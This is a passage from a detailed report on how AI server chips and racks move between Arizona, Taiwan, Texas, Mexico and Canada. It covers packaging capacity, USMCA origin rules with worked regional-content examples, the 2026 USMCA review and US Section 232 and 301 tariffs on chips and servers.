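The extra flights probably add little to the cost, but the Arizona fab depends on packaging lines in Taiwan, and packaging has been a bottleneck before. If those lines were full or cut off, the fab could keep making Blackwell dies, but nobody could turn them into accelerators.

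The United States already has some advanced packaging at Intel's plant in New Mexico. But Intel connects dies differently from TSMC, so a chip designer that wanted to switch would have to adapt its design and test it again. The plant is therefore more useful for future accelerators than for those now made in Arizona.

Two projects are meant to close the gap for TSMC's customers. A TSMC executive said in April that the company aimed to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029, as Nellis, Cherney and Lee (2026) reported in *TSMC plans to open chip packaging plant in Arizona by 2029*. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to start earlier, finishing its factory in Peoria, a suburb of Phoenix, by mid-2027 and beginning production by early 2028.

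Whether Amkor can take over Nvidia's packaging in 2028 depends on which methods its plant in Peoria, Arizona, offers. When TSMC and Amkor first agreed to work together in 2024, TSMC named CoWoS as a candidate and said that they would choose the technologies jointly. In April 2026 TSMC was still discussing the matter with Amkor. Two months later TSMC and Amkor (2026) announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. If the Peoria plant starts with simpler methods, Nvidia's chips may still have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging until TSMC's own packaging plant opens.

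Customers are acting as though they will need the plant. In July, Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor US$1.5 billion in advance for more US packaging and testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). In September, Amkor said that commitments already exceeded the 33,000 square meters of cleanroom space in the plant's first phase. A second phase will add 60,000 square meters, nearly tripling the total, and raise Amkor's investment to about US$12 billion. Construction of the second phase should begin in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029.

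The gap should therefore begin to close in 2028, but Arizona is unlikely to have enough capacity to package most of the accelerator chips it makes until around the end of the decade. Even then, the plants will need parts from abroad, including memory and substrates, the small, dense circuit boards that connect each module to the rest of the server. Nvidia's November agreements to expand substrate supply are with Taiwan's Kinsus and South Korea's Samsung Electro-Mechanics.

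### From Phoenix to Ciudad Juárez

Companies do not publish the path of individual chips, but the locations of their factories suggest how an Arizona-made GPU would reach a rack in Mexico:

1. TSMC makes the GPU dies in Phoenix and sends the wafers to Taiwan by air.
2. Memory makers ship HBM to Taiwan, mostly from South Korea, and TSMC packages it with the dies.
3. A contract manufacturer in Taiwan mounts the module on a board and builds the board into a compute tray.
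4. The tray goes to Ciudad Juárez for rack integration.
5. A truck carries the rack across the border, most often into Texas.

Phoenix is about 430 miles from Ciudad Juárez by road, but on this route the chip crosses the Pacific twice. Alternatively, the packaged module could go from Taiwan to Wistron's new plant in Fort Worth, become part of a board there, and then travel to Mexico for rack integration. The chip would still cross the Pacific twice, and it would cross the US-Mexico border one more time than on the first route.

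If Amkor's Peoria plant can package Nvidia's accelerators, a chip could take a much shorter route, from Phoenix to Peoria, Fort Worth and then Ciudad Juárez, without leaving North America. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* calls it reasonably possible that TSMC's Arizona fabs will eventually supply some of the chips for Mexican server plants, but notes that most still come from Asia.

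### Server assembly in Texas

Server assembly has moved to the United States much faster than chipmaking. In April 2025 Nvidia said it would build AI computers in Texas with Foxconn and Wistron, and mass production would ramp up in 12 to 15 months. Wistron opened its Fort Worth plant 15 months later, and was the first of Nvidia's contract manufacturers to reach mass production at a US plant, according to *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant* (Lee, 2026).

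Wistron's Texas plant makes boards for Nvidia's GB300, and the company plans to add boards for Vera Rubin. Evertiq's *Wistron opens Texas facility to produce Nvidia AI systems* (2026) gives the plant's size as 324,000 square feet and describes it as part of a combined US$700 million investment. The boards hold the most valuable parts of a server, but other factories, in the United States or elsewhere, still have to build them into trays and racks.

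Foxconn makes servers for Apple in Houston. It is spending US$71.9 million to expand the site by about 74,000 square feet, with construction due to end in early 2027, according to The Real Deal's *Foxconn to pour $72M into Apple AI server manufacturing facility in Houston* (2026). Apple uses these servers to run AI features for its own customers, so they are a separate business from the Nvidia systems that Foxconn also plans to build in the city.

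Wiwynn's plant near El Paso is the largest of these investments. *Wiwynn deepens US AI server footprint with US$1.6 billion Texas manufacturing hub* (Yu, 2026) places it in Socorro, in El Paso County. The US$1.6 billion in the title is more than ten times the US$150 million previously reported for Wiwynn in the county. The smaller figure may cover only an early stage.

Eight Taiwanese manufacturers have disclosed about US$2.9 billion of factory purchases and investment plans in Texas since January 2024, according to Wang (2026), in *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*. That is nearly half of their US total, so the total must be around US$6 billion. By comparison, the Financial Times reported that Taiwanese companies had spent a little over US$1.6 billion on Mexican factories since 2020.

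On these figures, Taiwanese companies have committed more money to Texas in less than three years than they have spent in Mexico in more than six. This suggests that they expect to make a lot of servers in the United States, and that the Texas plants are not just meant to please Washington. It does not mean that Texas can build more servers than Mexico, because land and construction usually cost more in Texas, the Texas total includes planned as well as actual spending, and many Mexican plants grew out of factories that the companies already owned.

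### Canada's part

Canada has packaged chips for decades, though it has no leading-edge fab. IBM's plant in Bromont, Quebec, is one of the largest chip assembly and test sites in North America. It is a few hours' drive from Albany, New York, where IBM develops new chip technology, so the company can design a packaging method in the United States and put it into production in Canada.

Both governments have tried to build on that link. In March 2023 they announced a cross-border packaging corridor, beginning with Bromont. In April 2024 IBM and the Canadian and Quebec governments announced about C$187 million of projects to expand the plant and its research, a small sum compared with Amkor's US$12 billion. When Nvidia announced more packaging capacity in November 2026, it named Amkor and the Taiwanese company SPIL, not IBM. Bromont could become useful for AI chips, but it is unlikely to close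 the packaging gap for accelerators made in Arizona.

Nvidia has arranged for Ciara, a Montreal computer maker, to assemble some AI servers in the city. Nvidia has reportedly also imported servers from Mexico for its Canadian operations. No production figures for Ciara are available, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers*. Canadian buyers can also import servers from Taiwan duty-free, so Ciara has no tariff protection and will have to compete on service, speed or the appeal of local assembly.

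Celestica, based in Toronto, is the largest Canadian company in AI hardware. It builds servers and network switches for large cloud companies. Its main plants for this work are in Thailand, Malaysia and Mexico, and it also has a factory in Richardson, Texas. Trade statistics therefore record much of its output as Asian or Mexican exports. The Atlantic Council warns that if North American content rules became too strict too soon, Celestica and other companies might leave Mexico and supply the United States from Taiwan or Thailand. The Council doesn't mention Canada as a likely alternative.

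Canada's government wants more computing capacity at home, partly so that researchers and companies need not rely on foreign data centers. Its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, announced in December 2024, set aside C$2 billion: up to C$1 billion for public computing infrastructure, up to C$700 million for private data-center projects and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. The money creates demand for servers, but a data center in Canada can meet the policy's main aim with racks from Mexico or Taiwan.

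### What it costs to build in the United States

TSMC took nearly five years to go from groundbreaking to production at its first Arizona fab, compared with about two years for a typical fab in Taiwan, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. Labor problems and rising costs delayed the project. TSMC seems to be learning, since it now expects the second fab to start slightly earlier than planned.

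Estimates of how much more TSMC's Arizona plant costs to run than its Taiwan sites vary widely. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites* gives the higher figure. Dan Hutcheson of the research company TechInsights estimated in 2025 that processing a wafer in Arizona cost less than 10% more. He reasoned that equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, accounts for most of the cost, while labor accounts for less than 2%. The two estimates may not cover the same expenses, and neither comes from TSMC's accounts.

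TSMC's own figures show that it can afford the difference. It expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points in the coming years. Its gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 was 66.4%. The expected reductions cover all its overseas fabs and depend on how much each one produces, so they cannot be used to calculate the extra cost of an Arizona wafer.

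There is no equally good cost comparison for server assembly, but wages give a rough idea. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* reports that General Motors workers earn about US$25 a day in Mexico and US$18 to US$32 an hour in the United States, a difference of about US$30,000 to US$58,000 a year per full-time worker. Mexican computer factories exported about US$1.4 million of goods per worker in 2025, so paying US wages would have added roughly 2% to 4% to the value of each machine.

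Server plants may pay differently from car plants, and the calculation leaves out benefits, buildings and differences in productivity. Even so, it explains why a company might pay US wages to avoid a tariff or a delay. The percentage has probably fallen since, because each worker now handles much more expensive hardware.

### Texas or Mexico?

The case for assembling servers in Texas is mainly that it reduces trade risk and puts production near customers. A finished rack that never crosses a border avoids border delays and changes to the rules for finished servers, although its imported parts remain exposed. Texas also has more than 400 data-center projects planned or under way, so many customers are close by. Wistron's chairman called US manufacturing unavoidable, according to *Wistron chairman says US manufacturing is unavoidable* (Lee, 2026), which cites regulatory, labor and tariff pressures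 on the industry.

Assembling AI servers in Texas rather than Mexico mainly affects tariffs, delivery times and jobs. It does less to reduce dependence on Asia. *Wistron's Texas AI factory shows why US manufacturing still needs Taiwan* (Lee, 2026) points to this continued dependence, and plants in Fort Worth and Ciudad Juárez rely on the same chip-packaging lines in Taiwan.

Some manufacturers combine US and Mexican production. Wiwynn runs plants in both countries, and Wistron can make boards in Texas for racks that other factories finish in Mexico. The Atlantic Council argues that a stronger Mexican electronics industry could also help US chipmakers, because a regional content requirement might encourage server plants in Mexico to buy chips from Arizona and Texas.

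That argument will be stronger once Amkor or TSMC can package accelerators in Arizona. Until then, Mexican plants can get those chips only through Taiwan. Mexico may also gain less than the argument implies. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* cites an estimate that chips make up as much as 95% of the value of a server's contents. If so, a company could meet a modest regional requirement with US chips alone, without buying any more from Mexican suppliers.

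For now there is enough demand for plants in both Texas and Mexico. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the Wistron opening that more factories were needed, and Mexican exports kept growing while the Texas plants opened. If demand fell, the two places would compete more directly, and companies with plants on both sides of the border would have to choose which to keep busy. Because wages are such a small part of the price, that choice could easily depend on US trade rules.

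## How servers from Mexico enter the United States duty-free

A server assembled in Mexico can enter the United States free of ordinary duty even if nearly all its parts come from Asia, because a provision in the USMCA exempts computers from the usual origin test. For years the provision made little difference, since servers from Taiwan owe no ordinary duty either. It became valuable in 2025, when the United States put extra tariffs on Mexican goods but exempted those that qualified under the USMCA.

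### The four steps of an origin claim

An importer starts by classifying the finished machine. For an AI rack, that means subheading 8471.50, as US customs ruled in Pegatron's case.

The importer then classifies the foreign parts, because many USMCA rules compare the parts' tariff codes with the finished good's. Pegatron's Taiwanese compute trays had the same code as the rack, which would be a problem under an ordinary rule of this kind.

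In the third step, the importer applies the rule of origin. A good that passes is "originating", meaning it counts as made in the USMCA region. USITC's *Modifications to the Harmonized Tariff Schedule to Implement the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2019) contains the general tests as they appear in US law. A good passes if it comes wholly from the region or if a factory there makes it only from originating materials. A factory can also use foreign materials if the good meets the rule for its product, which may require a tariff shift, a minimum regional value content or both. Foreign materials that don't make the required tariff shift are allowed if they make up no more than 10% of the good's price.

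Finally, someone has to certify the origin. The certification needs nine pieces of information, and the importer enters the code "S" on the customs declaration, according to *How to qualify a product for USMCA preferential treatment*, a guide from the trade-compliance vendor Tandom. With a valid claim, the importer gets the USMCA duty rate and, under the customs rules in the eCFR, is exempt from the merchandise processing fee, a small charge on imports.

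### Why servers skip the usual test

Tandom's summary lists three ways to qualify: a tariff shift, regional value content or a specified production process. Servers can also qualify under Article 2.10 of the treaty (International Trade Administration, *National Treatment and Market Access for Goods*, 2023).

Article 2.10 of the USMCA commits all three countries to charge no ordinary duty on listed computer goods, chips and network equipment from any country entitled to normal trade terms. Each country must also treat the listed computer goods as originating if they arrive from another USMCA country, "notwithstanding Chapter 4", which contains the rules of origin.

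| Good | Tariff code | Treated as originating if it arrives from Mexico? | Ordinary US duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, rack or compute tray | 8471.50 | Yes | None |
| Computer boards and other computer parts | 8473.30 | Yes | None |
| Computer power supplies | Certain items in 8504.40 | Yes | None |
| Chips | 8542 | Only if they meet the usual rule | None |
| Network switches | 8517.62 | Only if they meet the usual rule | None |
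| Fans shipped separately | Not on the list | Only if they meet the usual rule | Depends on the item |

US customs accepted Pegatron's rack for USMCA treatment, and the rack could hardly have qualified any other way. It could not pass a tariff shift because its trays did not change classification, and the trays must have been worth far more than 10% of the price. The general rules offer a fallback for some goods that share a subheading with their parts, but it requires at least 50% or 60% regional content, depending on the method of calculation, and covers only materials that the tariff classifies as parts. Customs classified the trays as processing units.

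A Mexican factory that builds a server from separate boards and chips changes the tariff classification of its materials, so the server might also meet a tariff-shift rule, but it doesn't need to.

Neither route sets a minimum regional value. A tariff shift compares tariff codes, so it treats a US$50 board and a US$50,000 board alike. Article 2.10 can do without an origin test because such tests, in a free-trade agreement, mainly stop importers from bringing foreign goods in through whichever member charges the lowest duty. If all three members charge no duty on servers from Taiwan, importers save no duty by sending them through Mexico.

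That reasoning no longer held once the United States added tariffs that exempted USMCA goods, because importing a server from Mexico could then save a great deal of money. Read literally, Article 2.10 requires only that the server be imported from Mexico, not that it be assembled there. Customs might still deny duty-free treatment to a Taiwanese server that only passed through Mexico on its way to Texas, on the ground that it was really an import from Taiwan.

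USMCA treatment also does not determine a server's origin for every purpose. Pegatron's rack, for example, still counted as Taiwanese for certain extra duties. Other tariffs, including the January 2026 chip tariff, apply regardless of origin.

### A rack with 5% regional content

Suppose that a factory in Ciudad Juárez sells a rack for US$3 million and that 5% of its value is regional, in the middle of the 3–7% range that the Financial Times reported for Mexican content. The usual formula is:

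**Regional value content = (transaction value − value of non-originating materials) ÷ transaction value × 100**

Transaction value is essentially the price paid for the good, under the treaty definition published by Global Affairs Canada, and the formula leaves out the cost of international shipping. Non-originating materials are the parts that do not count as made in the region. In this rack they cost US$2.85 million, so the result is:

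(3,000,000 − 2,850,000) ÷ 3,000,000 × 100 = 5%

The fallback test requires 60% under this method, which would allow at most US$1.2 million of non-originating materials, and the rack contains more than twice that amount.

The alternative method has a lower threshold, 50%, but the rack would still fail it. This method replaces the price with the factory's net cost, which excludes profit, marketing, royalties and shipping. If the excluded items came to US$90,000, the net cost would be US$2.91 million and the regional share only 2.1%. Under Article 2.10, however, the rack is originating and enters duty-free without either calculation.

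Parts made in the United States or Canada count in full toward regional content, just as Mexican parts do. A GPU designed in California but finished in Taiwan doesn't count at all, and its entire import price, including Nvidia's profit, goes into the non-originating total. The same is true of a GPU whose silicon comes from TSMC's Arizona plant if it is packaged in Taiwan, because an originating good has to be produced in the region. A rack can therefore have very low regional content even when American companies earn much of the money from it.

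Value-added statistics, which trace where a product's value was created, give a higher North American share. Brookings (2026) puts US value added at 22.9% of Mexico's computer and electronics exports to the United States in 2023. That figure covers many products besides servers and predates most of the AI boom, so it is weak evidence of the US share of a current AI rack's value.

### Bringing the parts into Mexico

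Mexico's IMMEX program lets export factories import parts temporarily without paying duty, provided they export the finished goods. Most of the companies in it are foreign-owned, and together they account for 60% of Mexico's manufacturing exports, according to Brookings.

The USMCA limits how much duty Mexico can waive on imported parts when the finished goods go to the United States or Canada. Under Article 2.5, the waiver cannot exceed the smaller of the Mexican duty on the part and the duty that the other country collects on the finished good. If a server rack contains US$20,000 of cooling equipment subject to a 10% Mexican duty, the duty is US$2,000. The United States collects no ordinary duty on the rack, so the smaller amount is zero and Mexico has to collect the full US$2,000. Mexico could waive the duty if the factory sold the same rack to Brazil.

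The limit makes no difference for the expensive parts, because Article 2.10 already requires Mexico to admit chips, boards and compute trays free of ordinary duty, even from Taiwan. IMMEX saves a server factory little duty on these parts, and its tax treatment is probably worth more. Certified companies can offset Mexico's 16% value-added tax on temporary imports. On the US$2.85 million of parts in the example, that tax would be US$456,000.

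Canada imports servers duty-free mainly under the Information Technology Agreement, which a group of World Trade Organization (WTO) members concluded in 1996. Members of the agreement charge no duty on computers, chips and many related products from any WTO member, whether or not it joined the agreement. A Canadian data center can therefore import a rack duty-free from Taiwan as well as from Mexico. Mexican racks can also enter under the USMCA, because the Government of Canada's *CUSMA Rules of Origin Regulations* (2020) list subheading 8471.50 among the Article 2.10 goods.

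Both Canada and the United States belong to the Information Technology Agreement and charge no ordinary duty on servers. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* contrasts Canada's duty-free treatment of Asian servers with the situation in the United States, where additional tariffs apply. Mexico never joined the agreement, so its own commitment to duty-free computer imports depends on the USMCA.

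### Why USMCA claims jumped in 2025

Importers claimed USMCA treatment for 49.5% of US imports from Mexico by value in December 2024 and for 76.1% in July 2025, according to Brookings. For imports from Canada, the share rose from 35.5% to 78.7% over the same period.

The main cause was the extra tariffs, which Brookings puts at about 25% on Mexican goods outside the USMCA and 35% on Canadian ones. Before 2025, many companies had little reason to certify goods that already entered duty-free or at a low rate. At 25%, certification is worth the paperwork, since a successful claim on the US$3 million rack would save US$750,000.

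The speed of the change also suggests that companies were certifying goods that already qualified, since they can't move a large part of their supply chains in seven months. Article 2.10 made certification especially easy for servers because a factory could keep all its Asian suppliers. Some companies making other products probably did change suppliers, and the totals do not separate the two responses.

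The increase was smaller where a USMCA claim was worth less. In July 2025, the share was 71.7% for manufactured goods from Mexico and 48.9% for those from Canada. Claims for transportation equipment fell, because separate tariffs on cars and metals applied even to goods that met the USMCA rules.

### The joint review

The USMCA runs for 16 years from July 1, 2020, with a joint review after six. At the review, each country states whether it wants to extend the pact for another 16 years. If all three agree, the new term begins. If any country declines, the three must meet every year until they agree or the pact expires.

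The United States had never put such a clause in a trade agreement before. Its purpose was to make governments update the pact regularly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). NAFTA, which the USMCA replaced, had become badly outdated, partly because only a threat to withdraw could force a renegotiation.

The United States declined to extend the USMCA on July 1, 2026, citing shortcomings in the agreement (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). The decision started the annual reviews but changed no tariff or origin rule. The agreement remains in force until July 1, 2036, and the three countries can still agree to extend it before then. Any of them can also leave with six months' notice.

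*USMCA shifts to annual review* (Chuang, 2026) cites the accounting firm PwC Taiwan on why this matters to Taiwanese manufacturers that use Mexico as a base for the US market. The 2036 expiry is probably not their main worry. Nvidia releases a new generation of racks about every year, and an assembly line costs little compared with the value of what it ships, so it can pay for itself long before 2036. A company deciding whether to build a new parts factory in Mexico may need more certainty, because it has to win customers before it earns anything back.

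Even if the USMCA expired, servers would still enter the United States free of ordinary duty under the Information Technology Agreement. Servers from Mexico would, however, lose any exemption from extra tariffs that depended on USMCA status.

The pact currently offers limited protection against such tariffs. The Atlantic Council's *In renegotiating the USMCA, Mexico should neither rush nor stall* notes that the pact does not limit the president's use of Section 232 or Section 301, and suggests that Mexico's main demand be protection from both. Mexico's aims look more modest. In June 2026, Latinvex summarized them as avoiding further harm, since about 80% of Mexican exports already entered duty-free, and seeking some relief for cars and metals.

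### Talks up to December 2026

The United States has negotiated mainly with Mexico and Canada separately, and has made more progress with Mexico. In mid-July, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that formal talks with Mexico were advancing, while Canada had not offered the concessions President Trump wanted (Forbes México, *EU dice que avanza en negociaciones comerciales con México*, 2026). A week later, he told the Senate Finance Committee that the aim was to reach provisional agreements by the end of the year (Forbes México, *Jefe de Comercio de EU busca alcanzar acuerdos provisionales sobre el T-MEC*, 2026).

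The rules of origin are on a slower schedule. Mexico's economy secretary, Marcelo Ebrard, said in late July that this part of the review could run into 2027 because the US proposals were complex, according to Forbes México's *Revisión a reglas de origen se extenderá a 2027, coincide Ebrard* (2026). An interim deal could therefore settle some tariffs while leaving the rules for electronics unresolved.

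Mexico seemed close to an interim trade deal with the United States in September. In *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?*, Baker Pineda (2026) warned that whatever Mexico conceded in return for tariff relief could become the starting point for the whole region. U.S. relations with Canada were worse. By early November, the United States was charging a 50% tariff on about US$20 billion of Canadian goods, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026).

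In early December, Greer said the three countries could reach an interim agreement at the upcoming G20 summit. Technical work might continue after they settled the main points, according to EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026). For now, the origin rules for servers are the same as when the pact took effect in 2020.

### What the governments want for electronics

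The US government wants stricter origin rules to rely less on other countries for key components, according to El Economista's *EU insiste en fortalecer reglas de origen del T-MEC* (2026). The government's published case for them focuses on cars, as did the first round of talks with Mexico, which also covered steel, aluminum and economic security, according to AS/COA's *Tracking the U.S.-Mexico Talks in the USMCA Review*.

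But Mexican business leaders told Saldaña (2026), in *Pretende EU ampliar las reglas del T-MEC*, that the United States has also proposed extending regional content requirements to semiconductors, electronics and critical minerals. They said the main goal was to shut out China. José Medina Mora, who heads Mexico's largest business federation, expected a decision on the new rules in 2027 and said each industry would need time to replace Asian suppliers. Lee's September report that Washington wanted tighter rules for AI hardware is consistent with this account. Neither government has published a draft rule for servers, so its details, including any percentage, are unknown.

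The White House wants more US content, according to Medina Mora, and Mexico replied that it would discuss only regional content. A cabinet made in Chihuahua would help a rack qualify under a regional rule, but under a US-content rule it would count no more than a cabinet from China.

Mexico does not oppose higher regional content in principle. Brookings notes that the goal largely matches the government's Plan México, but warns that strict requirements are expensive to meet and could discourage companies from using the pact. Ebrard predicted in August that origin rules would replace tariffs as a main subject of international trade disputes in 2027, according to ABC Color's *México prevé que reglas de origen serán el nuevo eje de disputa* (2026).

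Canada's position on electronics is less clear. Canada has less to lose than Mexico from a stricter server rule, because it exports few servers and can import them duty-free from anywhere. A stricter rule would still affect Celestica and other Canadian companies with plants in Mexico.

The United States also wants its neighbors to adopt similar policies toward China. CNAS's *Economic Security in North America* (2025) reports that Greer's office signaled before the review that it wanted changes to "promote alignment on economic security with Mexico and Canada". Mexico has moved some way in this direction by raising tariffs on many Asian goods. In November, Ebrard said that Mexico would also seek better proof of origin from the other members of a Pacific trade pact, which include Vietnam and Malaysia. Aristegui Noticias' *México buscará frenar triangulación comercial mediante reglas de origen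 en el TIPAT* (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from sending goods through a third country to disguise their origin. Stricter checks could affect server factories, since some of the components in Pegatron's rack come from Vietnam.

US companies have argued against broad changes to the origin rules. According to *Empresas de EU rechazan endurecer las reglas de origen* (Tapia, 2026), they say stricter rules could raise costs and hurt existing investments in Mexico and Canada, and they would prefer investment incentives, financing and closer customs cooperation. These companies have an interest in keeping cheap suppliers, but their warning about costs is plausible for servers, whose most expensive parts have few alternative sources. The Quincy Institute, a US foreign-policy think tank, instead recommends extending the origin rules to electronics and information technology.

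Any new rule for servers would have to change Article 2.10, which overrides the chapter on rules of origin. If negotiators only added a strict content requirement for computers to that chapter, servers from Mexico would still qualify without meeting it.

### The same rack under a 50% rule

The United States has sought a 50% US content requirement for cars, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers*. If the three countries applied a 50% regional requirement to servers, the US$3 million rack could contain at most US$1.5 million of non-originating materials. The factory would have to replace US$1.35 million of its foreign parts with regional ones.

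Buying cabinets, cables and cooling equipment in North America would leave this rack well short of the regional content requirement. If chips make up 95% of the value of a server's contents, which is a high estimate, all the other foreign parts in the rack cost about US$142,500. Buying them all in North America would raise regional content only from 5% to just under 10%. Even if chips made up only 70%, the maximum would be about 34%.

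The rack could pass only with chips that count as North American, which depends heavily on where they are packaged. When a part qualifies as originating, the formula counts its whole value as regional, including any foreign materials inside it. If the rack's GPU modules cost US$2 million and a plant in Arizona packaged them in a way that met the USMCA rule for chips, the non-originating total would fall to US$850,000 and regional content would rise to about 72%. This would be true even if the memory in the modules still came from South Korea.

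No plant in Arizona is due to package such modules before 2028, and capacity will be limited for some time after that. A 50% rule that took effect in 2027 would therefore disqualify most AI racks from Mexico, whatever their manufacturers did. A rule that gave companies several years to adjust could give Nvidia and its rivals another reason to package chips in the United States.

The cost of failing the test depends on US tariffs at the time. The ordinary duty would still be zero, so the manufacturer would lose almost nothing unless the US had an extra tariff on goods that don't qualify under the USMCA. With a 25% tariff like the one in 2025, it would owe US$750,000 on a rack with only US$150,000 of regional value. Many companies facing that duty would probably move final assembly to Texas and keep buying the same parts from Asia.

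## US tariffs on chips and servers

The United States charges no ordinary duty on servers, so the cost of importing one depends on the extra tariffs the government has added since 2025. In early December 2026, these probably added nothing to the price of the newest Nvidia racks. A wider chip tariff, which the administration has threatened since January, could change that within days.

### The January chip tariff

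President Trump signed the Section 232 chip proclamation on January 14, 2026, and the 25% duty took effect the next day. According to the findings in the Federal Register, the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. The Commerce Department had recommended starting with a very narrow tariff and imposing a broader one after trade negotiations.

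A product owes the January duty only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its tariff code is 8471.50 (processing units, including servers and racks), 8471.80 (other computer units) or 8473.30 (computer parts, including boards). Heading 8542, which covers bare chips, is not on the list.
2. It is, or contains, a chip whose computing power and memory bandwidth both fall within one of two narrow bands.
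3. The importer cannot claim an exempt use.

The bands appear in the proclamation's *Annex* (2026), which measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP). An importer calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations per second listed on the chip's data sheet by the number of bits in each input. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

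The lower band covers chips with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The upper band covers those with a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 and bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, infers that the tariff targets two older accelerators, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, when they pass through the United States on their way to China. The H200 falls in the lower band. Nvidia rates it at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, and its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second.

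Nvidia's newer GPUs exceed both bands. A Blackwell GPU has a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, and Rubin's is higher. (Even if customs treated each of Blackwell's two dies as a separate chip, 4,000 gigabytes per second would be too low for either band.) Importers therefore owe nothing under the January tariff on the GB300 and Vera Rubin racks that factories in Mexico assemble, whatever the racks are used for.

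The tariff's narrow bands probably kept more US server imports free of the duty in the first half of 2026 than the data center exemption did, because an importer needs the exemption only for a chip inside the bands. Hsiao gave the usual account, which credits the exemption with keeping most of those imports duty-free. The exemption would matter far more if a later tariff covered all advanced chips.

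### Exempt uses and the 100-megawatt condition

The exemptions cover data centers, repairs and replacements, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector, all within the United States. The commerce secretary can add other uses that strengthen the US technology supply chain.

The data center exemption covers only large AI facilities. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* defines a US data center as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. That is enough power for several hundred current Nvidia racks. A university with a small cluster of H200s could probably claim the research exemption, but a mid-sized cloud company might not qualify for any exemption. The words "new load" also make it unclear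 whether an old data center qualifies if it switches to AI without drawing more power.

Importers have to declare which exemption applies, but the January instructions do not specify what proof is required. White & Case notes that, under similar rules, customs requires records of the actual use. Such a requirement could be difficult for a contract manufacturer that sends servers to a warehouse in Texas before it knows which building they will end up in.

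### No USMCA relief and no refunds

USMCA origin does not reduce the tariff because the annex adds the same 25% to every rate in the tariff schedule, including the special rates for free-trade partners. An importer would owe US$750,000 on a US$3 million rack of H200s from Ciudad Juárez that has no exempt use, with or without a valid USMCA claim.

Importers can still get some relief through Chapter 98 of the US tariff schedule, part of which lets them deduct the value of some US-made components from the dutiable value of goods assembled abroad. The deduction does little for an H200 because TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. It could be worth more under a broader tariff if accelerators with dies made in Arizona qualified.

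The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that US customs normally gives when an importer re-exports goods. Without that ban, a company that brought in H200s for testing and then exported them to China could have recovered nearly all the duty. Importers also can't avoid the duty by using foreign-trade zones, where companies can store and process goods before paying duty. The importer has to fix a product's tariff status when it enters the zone, so building a covered board into another product there does not remove the duty.

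Only goods charged the 25% January tariff are exempt under it from the Section 232 duties on steel, aluminum, copper and vehicles. A Vera Rubin rack is outside the bands, so it needs a separate exemption from every other tariff that might apply.

### What replaced the emergency tariffs

The extra tariffs of 2025 on Mexico, Canada and most other countries relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law for national emergencies. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, as Troutman's *Forced Labor, Meet Section 301* (2026) explains. The decision ended the 25% tariff that had made USMCA certification valuable for Mexican servers, but it did not affect Section 232 tariffs.

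The administration first filled the gap with a temporary import charge under Section 122, a law that allows such charges for up to 150 days. The White House's *Annex I* (2026) set the charge at 10% from February 24 to July 24.

The Office of the US Trade Representative imposed duties under Section 301 on goods from 60 economies for failing to ban imports made with forced labor, or to enforce such a ban (USTR, 2026). The duties took effect on the day the measure they replaced expired. The rate is 10% for Mexico and Canada, and 12.5% for most economies that have neither a ban nor a commitment to adopt one. The rate for Taiwan is 10% or 12.5%, minus any ordinary duty.

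Goods that enter duty-free under the USMCA are exempt from the 10% duty that took effect in July. La Razón de México's *Nuevo arancel de 10% mantiene exención a productos del T-MEC* (2026) reports that Mexico's economy ministry confirmed this the day before the duty took effect. Semanario ZETA's *EU impone aranceles de 10% a México y otras 59 economías* (2026) puts the exempt share of Mexican exports at about 85%. A valid USMCA claim therefore saves at most 10% of a Mexican product's price, down from 25% a year earlier.

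Servers may be exempt from the Section 301 forced labor tariffs anyway. EY's *USTR finalizes Section 301 forced labor tariffs on 60 economies* (2026) notes that products already subject to Section 232 tariffs are exempt, and the law firm Honigman includes semiconductors among them. This exemption may not cover a rack outside the January bands, because it pays no Section 232 duty. But USTR also exempted products whose taxation could disrupt the whole economy, and in November it used a similar category to exclude servers from its proposed tariff on Taiwan, so the July list probably treats them the same way. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) also describes the duty as applying only to certain goods.

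An older Section 301 tariff still applies to Chinese chips. The rate has been 50% since January 2025, with another increase due in June 2027, according to JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip*. The tariff covers chips imported into the United States on their own, but not chips already built into a server in Mexico, unless customs decides that the server itself is Chinese.

### The threatened second phase

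The January proclamation also describes a second phase, in which the president may impose "significant" tariffs on chips, chipmaking equipment and products made from them. An offset program would give better treatment to companies that invest in US chip production.

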